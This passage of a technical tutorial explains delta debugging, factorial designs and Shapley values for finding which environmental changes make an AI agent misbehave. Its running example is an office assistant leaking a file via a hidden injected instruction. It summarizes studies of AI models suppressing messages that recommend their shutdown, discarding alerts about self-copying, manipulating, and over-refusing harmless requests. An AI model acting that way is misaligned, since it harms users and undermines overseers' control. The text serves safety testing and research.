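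3. Otherwise, test each complement, meaning everything except one part. If a complement produces the failure, drop the part that was missing and return to step 1 with *n* reduced by one, but never below 2.
4. If neither kind of test produces the failure, double *n*, up to the number of changes left, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when every part is a single change and no removal preserves the failure.

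The algorithm tests each small part of the set of changes before testing complements (everything except one part), because a small part that still produces the failure eliminates more changes at once. Complements are more likely to produce the failure, since a small part often lacks a necessary change.

In the best case, one change is responsible and every set containing it fails. With *N* changes, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ *N* tests in that case, or about 13 for 100 changes. The worst case is *N*² + 3*N* tests, or 10,300 for 100 changes. For five changes, the worst-case formula gives 40 tests, which is more than the 32 possible combinations, so the program should store its results to avoid repeating tests.

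Zeller and Hildebrandt's main example was a web browser that crashed while printing a page. Their program reduced 95 recorded user actions to three in 82 tests, and 896 lines of HTML to a single line in another 57 tests.

### Two orders, two answers

Suppose the tester lists the office assistant's changes in the order A, B, C, D, E. The algorithm splits them into {A, B} and {C, D, E} and tests the first part. The file leaks, so the algorithm discards C, D and E after one run. It then tests A alone and B alone, and neither produces a leak. With only two changes left, each is the other's complement, so testing the complements would repeat the same two runs. ddmin therefore stops and returns {A, B}.

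If the tester lists the changes as A, C, B, D, E, the first part is {A, C}. The agent also leaks with these two changes together but not with either one alone, so ddmin returns {A, C}. The agent is the same, but the order of the list determined whether the report attributes the leak to the broken permission check or the old policy.

Both searches took three runs because the useful pair was in the same half. The order A, D, E, B, C is less convenient:

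| Run | Changes on | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | behaves | Test the other half |
| 2 | E, B, C | behaves | Split into four parts: A; D; E; B and C |
| 3–6 | Each of the four parts alone | behaves | Test the complements |
| 7 | D, E, B, C | behaves | Test the next complement |
| 8 | A, E, B, C | leaks | Drop D |
| 9 | A, B, C | leaks | Drop E, then separate B from C |
| 10–11 | B alone, C alone | behaves | Test the complements |
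| 12 | A, C | leaks | Drop B and stop |

With only five changes, the tester can use a simpler method, which is to go through the list once, switching off each change in turn and leaving it off if the file still leaks. In the order A, B, C, D, E, the tester has to restore A and C but can leave B, D and E off, which gives {A, C} in five runs. The one-at-a-time removals that implicated only A were almost the same experiment. In those tests, however, the tester restored B before removing C, and so never saw that the leak also needed either B or C. Testing in groups becomes worthwhile when there are many changes and most are irrelevant.

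### What a 1-minimal set tells the tester

The ddmin algorithm guarantees a 1-minimal set, which produces the failure but stops producing it if any single change is removed. A different, smaller set may also produce the failure, and removing two changes together might leave the failure in place. Zeller and Hildebrandt settled for this weaker guarantee because ruling out every smaller set can require testing every combination of changes.

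{A, B} is a minimal *sufficient* set. The but-for and Halpern-Pearl definitions instead use sets whose alteration would have prevented the leak. {A, B} is not a complete list of causes, so the result doesn't rule out C.

The leak needs neither D nor E, because it still occurs under {A, B}, with both off. Removing them one at a time could not rule out that the leak needed at least one of them.

### Finding the other sets

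Zeller suggests undoing the changes found by the first search and searching again for the next set, and Zeller and Hildebrandt likewise suggest searching the remaining changes. For the office assistant, this means switching off A and B and testing {C, D, E}. The agent behaves, so the tester wrongly concludes that {A, B} was the only set. Searching the remaining changes finds only sets that share no member with the first one, and here both sets contain A.

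The tester should instead exclude the members of {A, B} one at a time:

- **B off, everything else on.** The file leaks, so there is another set without B. Minimizing {A, C, D, E} in that order returns {A, C}.
- **A off, everything else on.** The agent behaves. Under monotony, every set that produces the leak must contain A.
- **B and C off, everything else on.** The agent behaves, so no set can do without both B and C.

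The complete search takes eight runs besides the clean run and the original setup. It recovers the whole rule, A ∧ (B ∨ C), by testing only 10 of the 32 combinations. The tester infers the results of the other 22, which is valid only if monotony holds.

Any further minimal set must lack at least one change from each set already found. The tester can use this to choose what to exclude next, but the list of minimal sets may become long, since ten changes can have up to 252.

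The complete list also shows which repairs work, because a repair has to remove at least one member from every set on it. This rule gives the two but-for causes from before, {A} and {B, C}. A tester who stopped at {A, B} might repair only the permission check, which isn't enough.

### Isolating a single difference

Sometimes the tester only needs a failing run and a passing run that differ by a single change. Zeller and Hildebrandt's more general algorithm, dd, keeps one set of changes that produces the failure and another that doesn't. It shrinks the failing set when a test fails and grows the passing set when a test passes. It stops when it can't narrow the difference between them any further.

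For the office assistant, the passing set starts empty and the failing set starts as {A, B, C, D, E}. Testing {A, B} produces a leak, so {A, B} becomes the new failing set. Testing {A} produces no leak, so {A} becomes the new passing set. The two sets now differ only in B, so the search ends after two runs. When A is on and C, D and E are off, switching on B causes the leak. B passes the but-for test here, unlike in the original run, because C is off.

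If every test clearly passes or fails, dd works like a binary search and returns exactly one change in at most about log₂ *N* tests. In a test of the GCC compiler, minimizing a program that caused a crash took 731 tests, while isolating a two-character difference took 59. The drawback of isolating a difference is that the tester has to understand everything the two runs have in common. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller applied the same search to the values in a program's memory at several points during a failing run.

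The two transcripts are useful in themselves because they show where the agent's behavior first differs when the tester has changed only one thing. If the agent can behave differently in identical runs, that first difference may still be due to chance.

### When removing more brings the failure back

Suppose a test of the office assistant has two other changes. G is a notice that outside transfers now need a security code, and H is a message containing a code. With both on, the agent uses the code and sends the file. With only G on, it stops because it has no code. With only H on, it stops because it treats the unexplained code as a scam. With neither on, it sends the file as before, provided A and B are on.

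If the tester starts with A, G, B and H in that order, the agent leaks with all four changes but not with either half, any single change, or any three, so the algorithm returns all four. That set is 1-minimal, but {A, B} alone also causes the leak. Adding G to {A, B} stops the leak, so this agent violates monotony.

When ddmin returns a small set, testing the removal of each pair of changes takes few tests. Four changes form six pairs, and these tests would show that G and H can be removed together. Running ddmin again with the changes in a different order also helps. With the order A, B, G, H, ddmin tests {A, B} first and finds that it still produces the failure.

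When monotony fails, ddmin can also return a cause that was not active in the original run. Zeller and Hildebrandt imagine a program that fails whenever an HTML tag is opened but not closed. Given the input `<A></A><B>`, the program fails because of `<B>`. But ddmin may cut the input after the first tag and return `<A>`, which causes a failure only because the search removed `</A>`. The same could happen in an agent test that contained a hidden instruction and a later message retracting it. Removing the retraction would reinstate an instruction that played no part in the original leak.

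Zeller's 1999 definition excludes such answers by requiring that no larger set containing the same changes passes. Checking this completely would again take an exponential number of tests. A practical check is to remove the supposed cause from the original failing setup. If the failure remains, either the original run had another sufficient cause or the search has found a different problem, and the tester should read the transcript before deciding on a cause.

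### Changes that cannot be separated

Some combinations of changes don't make a meaningful test. Suppose change A is an instruction to send the file to the address in a supplier record, and a separate change alters that record. If the tester removes only the altered record, the agent may find no address and stop with an error. The tester then learns little about whether the agent would have followed the instruction.

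Delta debugging has a third outcome, *unresolved*, for such cases. The algorithm doesn't count an unresolved result as a failure, so it keeps the changes and tries smaller groups. This avoids a false conclusion but can waste a lot of time. In the GDB search, most of the first 457 tests were unresolved, often because the algorithm had separated changes that depended on each other. Grouping the changes by directory, file and shared names, and adding missing related changes when a build failed, reduced the search from 470 tests to 289 and from 48 hours to 20.

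For an agent, the tester can apply or remove the instruction and the supplier record together. Runs in which the agent crashes or never receives one of the changes should also count as unresolved. To test the grouped changes separately later, the tester can replace one with a neutral version, such as a valid supplier record with a harmless address, so that the run still makes sense.

### Drift to a different failure

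As the search removes changes, the agent may start failing for another reason. Zeller and Hildebrandt saw the same problem when they fed random characters to Unix programs. They reduced a 1,000-character input that crashed a text formatter to two characters in 55 tests, but the two characters caused a different crash. When they required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, the smallest input had 60 characters and took 3,547 tests to find.

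For the office assistant, an outcome check that counted the sending of any confidential file as the failure could lead the search to a different failure. With A removed, the agent might send a supplier another company's price list because the old policy allowed it, and the tester would then drop A even though the original leak needed it. Recording the file, the recipient and the method of sending would help distinguish the two failures.

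An overly strict check makes almost any change seem necessary, as the email thread did when the outcome included the step number. Zeller and Hildebrandt make the same point about programs, noting that only the complete original input reproduces the complete original behavior. The check should therefore include only what makes the leak the same safety problem.

### When the agent is random

The algorithm treats every test result as final, so a chance result can send the search in the wrong direction. In the random version of the office assistant, the three-run search works as described only 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.95²). For the 12-run search in the table, the chance that every run gives its usual result is 32%.

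A chance leak is worse than a chance clean run. If A alone happens to leak, ddmin discards B and never restores it, whereas if {A, B} happens not to leak, ddmin usually just keeps some changes it could have removed. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance of getting all 12 results right to about 83%, but takes 60 runs. Testing the final set with fresh runs is still worthwhile.

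A majority vote doesn't work when the original failure occurs in well under half of runs. If the agent leaks in 20% of runs with all the changes applied, most groups of five runs won't have a majority of leaks, and ddmin will be unable to remove anything. The tester has to check instead whether a smaller set produces the failure about as often as the original set did.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) applied this approach to two simulated systems in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. The first was an industrial elevator dispatcher that uses a randomized search to assign elevators. Each of its six test inputs contained a day's traffic of 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The second was a small mobile robot, steered by a neural network, on three model racing circuits. Its randomness came from the physics simulator, image processing and communication delays.

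Their basic method tests each shortened input like this:

1. Group the original input's failures into clusters of similar failures and select the most common cluster.
2. Run the shortened input 30 times and count the failures that belong to this cluster.
3. Use Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, to check that the failure is still about as frequent.
4. Use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements, to check that the failures still have similar characteristics.

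The clusters guard against drift, and comparing failure rates deals with failures that occur only sometimes. The method accepts a shorter input if the odds ratio between the failure rates is below 1.68, which would allow a fall from 80% to about 70%. The Mann-Whitney check treats finding no significant difference as a sign of similarity, which is weak evidence when there are few failures to compare.

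Repeating every test is slow. One full-day elevator simulation took 224 to 369 seconds, so running 30 in a row would take two to three hours, though shortened inputs take less. A faster version runs each shortened input once and continues if the failure looks typical of the original. If it doesn't, or when the search ends, the program runs the input 30 times and goes back to an earlier input if necessary.

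Valle and colleagues ran each method ten times per scenario. The faster version had a lower median search time in all six elevator scenarios and on all three circuits, but the difference was statistically significant in only two elevator scenarios and on one circuit. It also shortened the inputs significantly more in three elevator scenarios and on two circuits. A third version, which began from moments when all the elevators were standing still, shortened the input significantly further in one elevator scenario, took about 43 minutes longer in another, and made no significant difference for the robot.

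The minimized inputs reproduced the original failure more reliably than the full inputs did. In three elevator scenarios, both the basic and the faster method produced inputs that triggered the failure every time. On two of the robot's circuits, the median reproduction rate with the faster method was 100%, and on the third it was above 80%. Valle and colleagues suggest this is because a shorter run has fewer opportunities to diverge by chance before the failure. This is plausible, but selection may explain part of the increase, since the method rejects inputs that trigger the failure much less often than the original does.

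The same thing could happen with an agent. If the office assistant sometimes runs out of steps on the long email thread before it reaches the invoice, removing the thread will make the leak more frequent. The smaller test is then better for studying the leak, but its leak rate is not an estimate of the rate in the original setup.

Valle and colleagues' methods mostly look for a later point at which to start the simulation and keep everything from there to the failure. They don't choose among arbitrary combinations, as one could with a set of switches. The statistical checks would still work with ddmin, but the reported search times are a poor guide to how long an agent investigation would take.

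### Tests on language models and game-playing agents

None of these studies tests ddmin on a set of environmental changes for an LLM agent. Sharma's search for the smallest joint repair in a payment system uses a similar method but involved no language model. The work on language models minimizes the text of a prompt, usually with one response per test and no tools.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses delta debugging to study over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. The program removes sentences and then words from a refused prompt, and a second model judges whether each new response is still a refusal. For the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the program isolated the word "kill". The model answered when "kill" was replaced with "terminate". Across two collections of harmless prompts, rewriting only the isolated words reduced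 refusals by 69% on average.

That is good evidence that the isolated words often matter. Many refusals remain unrepaired, though, perhaps because some prompts contain a second trigger, like the old policy in the office assistant's case. Zhou and colleagues return only one trigger per prompt to save queries, and they warn that a fragment may be refused for a different reason than the full prompt. For example, their program isolated "create misleading" from a question about writing a misleading email for a security training exercise. This removed the harmless purpose, so the fragment may look worse to the model than the full question did.

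*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) minimized a prompt containing worked examples of how to translate programming requests into logical expressions. The model had to give the same logical expressions for two test requests as it had with the full prompt. Across six models at two temperatures, the minimization removed 65.3% of the characters on average, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. Much of the prose could be removed, but the labels and logical expressions were mostly necessary.

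To deal with randomness, Alfageeh and colleagues repeated each successful test and treated the result as unresolved if the second attempt didn't match. For the random office assistant, this rule would require two leaks in a row. The chance of accepting a set that normally doesn't leak would be only 0.25%, but the chance of rejecting {A, B} would be 36%. The errors would mostly leave too many changes in the final set, which is usually the safer mistake.

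Smaller failing cases can also help a model repair a fault. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write ddmin-style reducers for 200 faulty programs. The failing input shrank with 95% of the reducers, and the average reduction was 89.1%. Showing the repair models the shorter input instead of the full one increased the share of programs they fixed within ten attempts by up to 53.8%.

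The closest test of injected environmental changes is *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, in which Li, Lee and colleagues studied game-playing programs that do well in a simulator but worse in an environment that differs from it. In one experiment, a program scored 21 points at the video game Pong in the normal simulator and 15 when the screen went black at 15 random moments. Only two of the blackouts caused the drop. The first came more than 50 steps before the program lost a point, so someone checking only the moments just before the loss would probably have missed it.

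The method divides the run into blocks of time. It replaces different combinations of blocks with the normal simulator's behavior and uses Shapley values to estimate how much of the lost score each block explains. It then discards blocks with almost no effect and divides the rest again. Removing the blackouts it identified recovered all of the lost score in every test. The method needed 28 to 156 simulations for runs of 100 to 3,000 steps. Scoring every step separately needed about 750 simulations for 100 steps and 4,200 for 300, and for runs of 500 steps or more it mostly failed within the limit of 5,000 simulations.

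The guarantee behind Li and colleagues' method holds only if few steps matter, their effects don't cancel, and a block's score is close to the sum of its steps' scores. The office assistant example doesn't meet the last condition. Suppose the first two blocks are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. Repairing the second block never makes a difference, because the file leaks anyway when A and B are on and stays inside the company when they are off. The method would therefore discard C in the first round. Repairing B would then make no difference either, because C is still on, so the method would identify A alone as the cause.

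## Measuring changes that act together

A tester who has found a minimal set of changes that is enough to cause the leak still doesn't know how often each change matters or how much its effect depends on the others. To find out, the tester has to vary several changes at once over many runs. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ronald Fisher and other statisticians worked out how to plan such experiments for farm trials, each of which took a whole growing season.

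### Running every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of the changes, which for the office assistant means 32. The main effect of a change is the average leak rate over the combinations where it is on, minus the average over those where it is off. In the fixed version:

- The file leaks in 12 of the 16 combinations with A and in none of the 16 without it, so A has a main effect of 0.75.
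- It leaks in 8 of the 16 combinations with B and in 4 of the 16 without it, so B has a main effect of 0.25. C has the same.
- It leaks in 6 of 16 combinations whether D is on or off, and the same goes for E, so both have a main effect of zero.

The design also measures interactions. Switching on B raises the average leak rate by 0.5 when A is on and by nothing when A is off, so the interaction between A and B is +0.5. (Some textbooks halve this number.) B also raises the rate by 0.5 when C is off and by nothing when C is on, so their interaction is −0.5. A positive interaction here means the two changes need each other, and a negative one means either can substitute for the other.

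Every run counts toward every effect, so 32 runs give 16 runs with each of the five changes and 16 without it. Removing the changes one at a time would take 96 runs to match this, 16 for each removal and 16 for the original setup, and would not measure the interactions.

In the random version, the agent leaks in 42.5% of runs with B and 23.75% of runs without it, so B has a main effect of about 19 percentage points. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting an effect of this size takes about 97 runs per arm, or six or seven runs of each combination. The same runs can also be used to measure the effects of the other four changes. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many runs, because an interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the data.

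Some recent safety studies use factorial designs. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) varies the instructions, the incentive and the task difficulty in six environments, with five kinds of instruction, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crosses three ways of organizing a team of agents with two alignment settings, and its first part has 25 runs in each of the six cells. For a yes-or-no outcome, 25 runs per cell can reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more between two cells. Pooling the three ways of organizing the team gives 75 runs per alignment setting, which lowers this threshold to about 23 points.

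### Why B has an effect on average but not in the original run

B has a main effect of 0.25, even though removing B from the original setup changes nothing. The other four changes can be on or off in 16 combinations, and B makes a difference only in the four where A is on and C is off, so its average effect is 4/16. C was on in the original setup, which is why removing B made no difference there.

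The average depends on how often the tester switches on the other changes. If A is on in a fraction *p*<sub>A</sub> of runs and C in a fraction *p*<sub>C</sub>, independently of each other, then:

average effect of B = *p*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>)

With both fractions at one half, this gives 0.25. Removing B from the full set means both fractions are 1, and adding B to a clean run means both are 0. The result is zero both times, so the two obvious one-at-a-time tests measure B only in settings where it can't affect the outcome.

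The average effect of A is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>C</sub>), which is 0.75 in the factorial experiment but about 0.07 at the rates assumed earlier for ordinary use. An average effect measured in the laboratory predicts the effect in real use only if the experiment combines the conditions in the same proportions as real use.

### Running only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing a carefully chosen part of the combinations. The cost is that the tester can no longer tell certain effects apart. The following eight runs are a quarter of the office assistant's 32 combinations, and each change is on in four of them:

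| Run | Changes on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, E | behaves |
| 2 | A | behaves |
| 3 | B, E | behaves |
| 4 | C, D | behaves |
| 5 | B, C | behaves |
| 6 | A, B, D | leaks |
| 7 | A, C, E | leaks |
| 8 | A, B, C, D, E | leaks |

The estimated effects of 0.75 for A and 0.25 each for B and C are correct, but the estimates for D and E, also 0.25, are wrong. In this design, D is on exactly when A and B are both on or both off, so its effect can't be distinguished from the interaction between A and B. E has the same problem with A and C. All eight runs would also fit a rule that the agent leaks when A is present with D or E. A tester who believed that rule would blame both the note about the logs and the email thread, and would wrongly rule out the broken permission check.

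Eight more runs solve this. Each one repeats a run in the table with every on/off setting reversed. In the reversed runs, D and E seem to have effects of −0.25, which cancel their false effects from the first eight runs, while A, B and C keep their correct values.

Another design with 16 runs turns E on whenever an even number of the other four changes are on. It correctly estimates every main effect and every interaction between two changes, except the one between D and E. The estimate for that interaction is −0.5, although neither D nor E has any effect. The −0.5 comes from the three-way interaction among A, B and C, which this design can't distinguish from an interaction between D and E.

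Statisticians grade these designs by their resolution. A Resolution III design, like the eight runs in the table, confounds main effects with two-way interactions. A Resolution IV design separates main effects from two-way interactions but confounds some two-way interactions with each other. Resolution V, like the last design, confounds two-way interactions only with interactions among three or more changes.

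In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a Resolution IV design to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. They varied four aids for the agent and ran eight of the 16 possible combinations. The aids were a search tool for the documentation, a validator the agent could call, a check that stopped it from finishing with an invalid file, and a cheat sheet. On the easier set of tasks, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of the other three changed it by 0.011 or less. The design can't separate the interaction between the search tool and the final check from the interaction between the validator and the cheat sheet. Calculated from the published scores, the sum of these two interactions is about −0.02. That is larger in magnitude than the effect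 of any single aid except the search tool, but it may be noise because each combination was run only three times.

### Random assignment and odds ratios

When the list of changes is long, or some changes have many versions, it is easier to choose a setting for each change at random in every run. Because the choices are independent, no change systematically occurs with another change or with a particular pair of others. An interaction then adds noise to the estimate of a main effect, rather than a fixed error like the one that made D appear to cause the misbehavior, and more runs reduce that noise.

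Testers usually analyze such data with logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a leak rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. For the office assistant, the basic model is:

log(odds of a leak) = *b* + *c*<sub>A</sub>A + *c*<sub>B</sub>B + *c*<sub>C</sub>C + *c*<sub>D</sub>D + *c*<sub>E</sub>E

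Each letter is 1 if its change is on and 0 if it is off. Switching on A multiplies the odds by exp(*c*<sub>A</sub>), the odds ratio for A.

Odds ratios suit rare failures. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by more than five and the second by less than 1.2. A tester worried about rare leaks will care much more about the first.

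This basic model assumes that a change multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else is going on. The office assistant breaks that assumption badly. In the random version, B multiplies the odds of a leak by 76 when A is on and C is off, and has no effect otherwise. If we fit the model to a very large number of runs spread evenly over all 32 combinations, it gives odds ratios of about 56 for A, 4.8 each for B and C, and 1 for D and E. The ranking is sensible, but some of the predictions are poor:

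| Changes on | True leak rate | Rate the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 5% | 27% |
| All except B | 80% | 64% |
| All five | 80% | 90% |

Repairing the permission check would leave the leak rate at 80%, but the model predicts a drop from 90% to 64%. Adding terms for the interactions among A, B and C makes the model exact, but the tester has to think to include them and needs enough runs to estimate them.

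### Shapley values

Main effects don't add up to the total effect. The office assistant's main effects sum to 1.25, but making all five changes together raises the leak rate by only 1. The Shapley value gives each change a share of the credit, and these shares do add up to the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members.

To compute it, start from the clean run and switch on the changes one at a time in a random order. In the fixed version, the change that makes the leak appear gets all the credit for that order, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. D and E never make the leak appear, so only the order of A, B and C matters:

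| Order | Change that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for A, 1/6 each for B and C, and 0 for D and E. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the leak rate with the set of changes *S* switched on and *n* is the number of changes, the value for change *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

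where the sum runs over all sets *S* that don't contain *i*. In the random version, where the five changes together raise the leak rate by 75 percentage points, A gets 50 points and B and C get 12.5 each.

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, changes with interchangeable roles get equal shares, a change that never matters gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two outcomes are the sums of the shares for each. These conditions are reasonable for dividing credit, but none of them concerns the effect of repairs. Repairing B alone does nothing, although its share is 1/6, and repairing both B and C stops the leak completely, although their combined share is only 1/3.

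Very different agents can also have the same Shapley values. Suppose a second assistant leaks the file whenever A is present, and also whenever B and C are present together, which is the rule A ∨ (B ∧ C). Its Shapley values are the same as the first assistant's (2/3, 1/6 and 1/6), and so are its main effects (0.75, 0.25 and 0.25). Blocking the hidden instruction stops every leak by the first assistant, but the second still leaks when B and C are both present. Their interactions differ, however. The interaction between B and C is −0.5 for the first assistant and +0.5 for the second.

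The shares also depend on how finely the tester divides the environment. If the tester puts B and C on a single switch labeled "weakened safeguards", that switch gets a share of 1/2 and A's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the agent has not changed.

*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the steps of a run. Its single-step test can misassign responsibility when a failure needs two bad steps. If the agent redraws one bad step while the other stays fixed, each step looks fully responsible and the failure is counted twice. If the agent redraws both, each may look irrelevant. The Shapley version holds a set of steps at their recorded actions, has the agent choose the rest again, and measures how often the run still ends badly. It does this for random orders of the steps, pairing each order with its reverse to reduce noise. It measures each set again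 each time it comes up, because reusing stored results would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

The test used an artificial three-step model that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third about 0. The values summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. The single-step effects in the same run added up to more than the total. A real agent may take dozens of steps, so the number of possible sets of steps is enormous, and each set needs repeated runs.

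### Twelve factors in eleven environments

AISI has used random assignment on a large scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models act in ways people would disapprove of, which they call unsanctioned behavior. They built 11 test environments, some variations on the same scenario. In one, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system copying itself out of the company. Another language model judged each run against a written description of the unsanctioned behavior.

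The team varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent that plans ahead to protect its goals:

- whether the model had a stated goal;
- whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted;
- whether the model faced replacement or some other threat;
- whether anyone would review its actions;
- whether the unsanctioned action would actually work;
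- whether its reasoning was supposedly private.

The other six factors were instructions against misaligned behavior, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. Several factors had five to eight versions, so a full factorial design would have needed about 7.4 million combinations per environment. The team instead drew settings at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The judge found unsanctioned behavior in 21% of the samples.

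The analysis used a logistic model with a term for each factor and no interactions. When the team pooled several models or environments, they gave each model-environment pair its own baseline but used the same factor effects for all pairs. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behavior, and instructions about acting independently. Clear effects of goals and goal conflicts went in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of human review were weaker still.

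The unsanctioned action's chance of success made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models don't act mainly on the consequences they expect. But they warn that the models may have missed the signals about success, which were often much subtler than the several paragraphs used to signal a threat or a conflict.

The strategic and non-strategic groups had about equal predictive power. The team fitted the statistical model with each group of factors alone, with both and with neither. They then calculated the strategic group's Shapley value, which is the average improvement in fit from adding that group first and adding it second. For most of the 17 AI models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for between 30% and 70% of the predictive power, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

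More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but this finding came largely from one environment, in which a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The newest Claude models in the study almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification, which counted as unsanctioned because the request was urgent. After the team excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, while most other effects barely changed. The effect of a goal conflict therefore depends on the environment, which a pooled model without interactions cannot show.

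Järviniemi and colleagues hardly tested interactions between the factors themselves. In one exploratory analysis, they checked whether the chance of success mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or when it was given particular advice about reasoning, and they found no significant interactions. They did not go further because interactions are harder to estimate than main effects, are probably smaller, and might average out across models and environments. The last reason is a good argument for measuring interactions within a single environment, as someone investigating a particular failure needs to do.

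Interactions may explain some of the behavior that the logistic model failed to predict. For a few pairings of AI model and environment, the team ran 30 samples of each selected configuration and estimated how well the best possible formula could predict the behavior from the settings. On average, the logistic model did about half as well as that, even with extra terms for details specific to each environment. Details that the logistic model left out could also account for part of the gap. For one AI model, the random choice of transcripts it was shown seems to have mattered a great deal.

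### Tuning the test until the agent fails

In the first versions of these environments, the models usually did nothing wrong, so the team reworked them until unsanctioned behavior appeared. This can lead to circular analysis, in which the tester selects a test because it shows an effect and then treats the same test as evidence for that effect.

Suppose a tester believes that threats make an agent misbehave. They write 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, run each 20 times, and keep the version with the most failures. If the true failure rate is 2% for every version, with or without the threat, there is a 71% chance that at least one version fails two or more times out of 20. The tester then removes the threat from that version, sees no failures in the next 20 runs, and wrongly concludes that the threat caused the failures.

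New runs of the chosen version with the threat still in place would expose this kind of luck. They wouldn't help if the chosen wording really does work better alongside a threat. In that case, the comparison is unfair however many runs it includes, because the tester searched for wording that works well with the threat but never for wording that works well without it.

Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and factor settings, and keeping the revisions that raised the average rate of misbehavior. This is a good solution, and it takes little extra work because the switches already exist. It doesn't make the environments realistic, as they acknowledge, because the scenarios are still built to produce bad behavior.

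One remaining weakness is that the random choices favored settings the team expected to cause trouble. A stated goal was present in 89% of samples and a goal conflict in 75%, while each instruction to consult people appeared in only 5%. Revisions therefore suited the common settings best, which could make the rare, safer ones look safer than they are. This concern is real because the factors with the largest effects are among those the team sampled unevenly. But the unsanctioned action was also set up to succeed in 85% of samples, and that factor had little effect, which suggests that uneven sampling alone doesn't create large effects.

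### A cause hidden behind stronger ones

The clearest example of an interaction in a real model comes from a much smaller investigation by Aditya and Gerson in the MATS research program. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this monitoring in the email to investors, although its task was to make the pitch as compelling as possible.

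Replacing the surveillance material with mundane content reduced disclosure to zero, so the model was reacting to something in that material. The investigators then changed possible reasons for disclosing one at a time. Removing the ethical content, by having the product track vehicles instead of people, lowered the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%. Adding a statement that investors faced no risk lowered it to 54%, adding a legal assessment lowered it to 56%, and removing a sentence about the model working in an automated process lowered it to 51%. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when they removed several of the reasons at once.

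Disclosure also depended on the recipient. With the same documents, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was mainly protecting people who were about to make a financial decision. But removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single edit to the reasons, so neither that motive nor the ethical content explains the disclosures alone.

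They also moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden, with different results depending on what else they had removed:

| Other edits | Disclosure, Myanmar | Disclosure, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 59% |
| Several stronger reasons removed | 18% | 13% |
| The same, and a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business also removed | 19% | 3% |

The last two rows resemble B and C in the office assistant. Starting from 18%, changing the country alone lowers disclosure by 5 points, and removing the misrepresentation cue alone doesn't lower it at all. Doing both lowers it by 15 points. Either the original country or the cue seems able to give the model a reason to disclose, so removing only one has little effect. A tester who changed only the country in the original setup would probably have ruled it out as a cause.

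The pattern is even stronger in odds than in percentages, which can mislead when rates are close to zero. Moving the company to Sweden divides the odds of disclosure by 1.3 in the first row, 1.5 in the second and 7.6 in the third.

The interaction is less certain than it appears in the table. The investigators mention 70 disclosures to investors, which at a 65% rate would mean about 108 runs. If the other cells had around 100 runs each, the 16-point drop in the last row would be clearly real, while the 5-point drop in the row above could easily be chance. But the interaction is the 11-point difference between those drops, and its 95% interval would run from about −2 to 24. Finding a significant effect in only one of two settings does not by itself establish that the effect changed.

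### Two faults at once

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of faults directly while developing a system that automatically improves coding agents. They replayed 297 recorded runs in which an agent had solved a programming task, to check that each still succeeded. They then inserted a fault at one step and replayed the run. Over 3,868 tests with 15 kinds of fault, 35.7% of the runs failed. The failure rate ranged from 0.4% when the fault shortened the agent's context to 99.2% when it duplicated a loop of retries.

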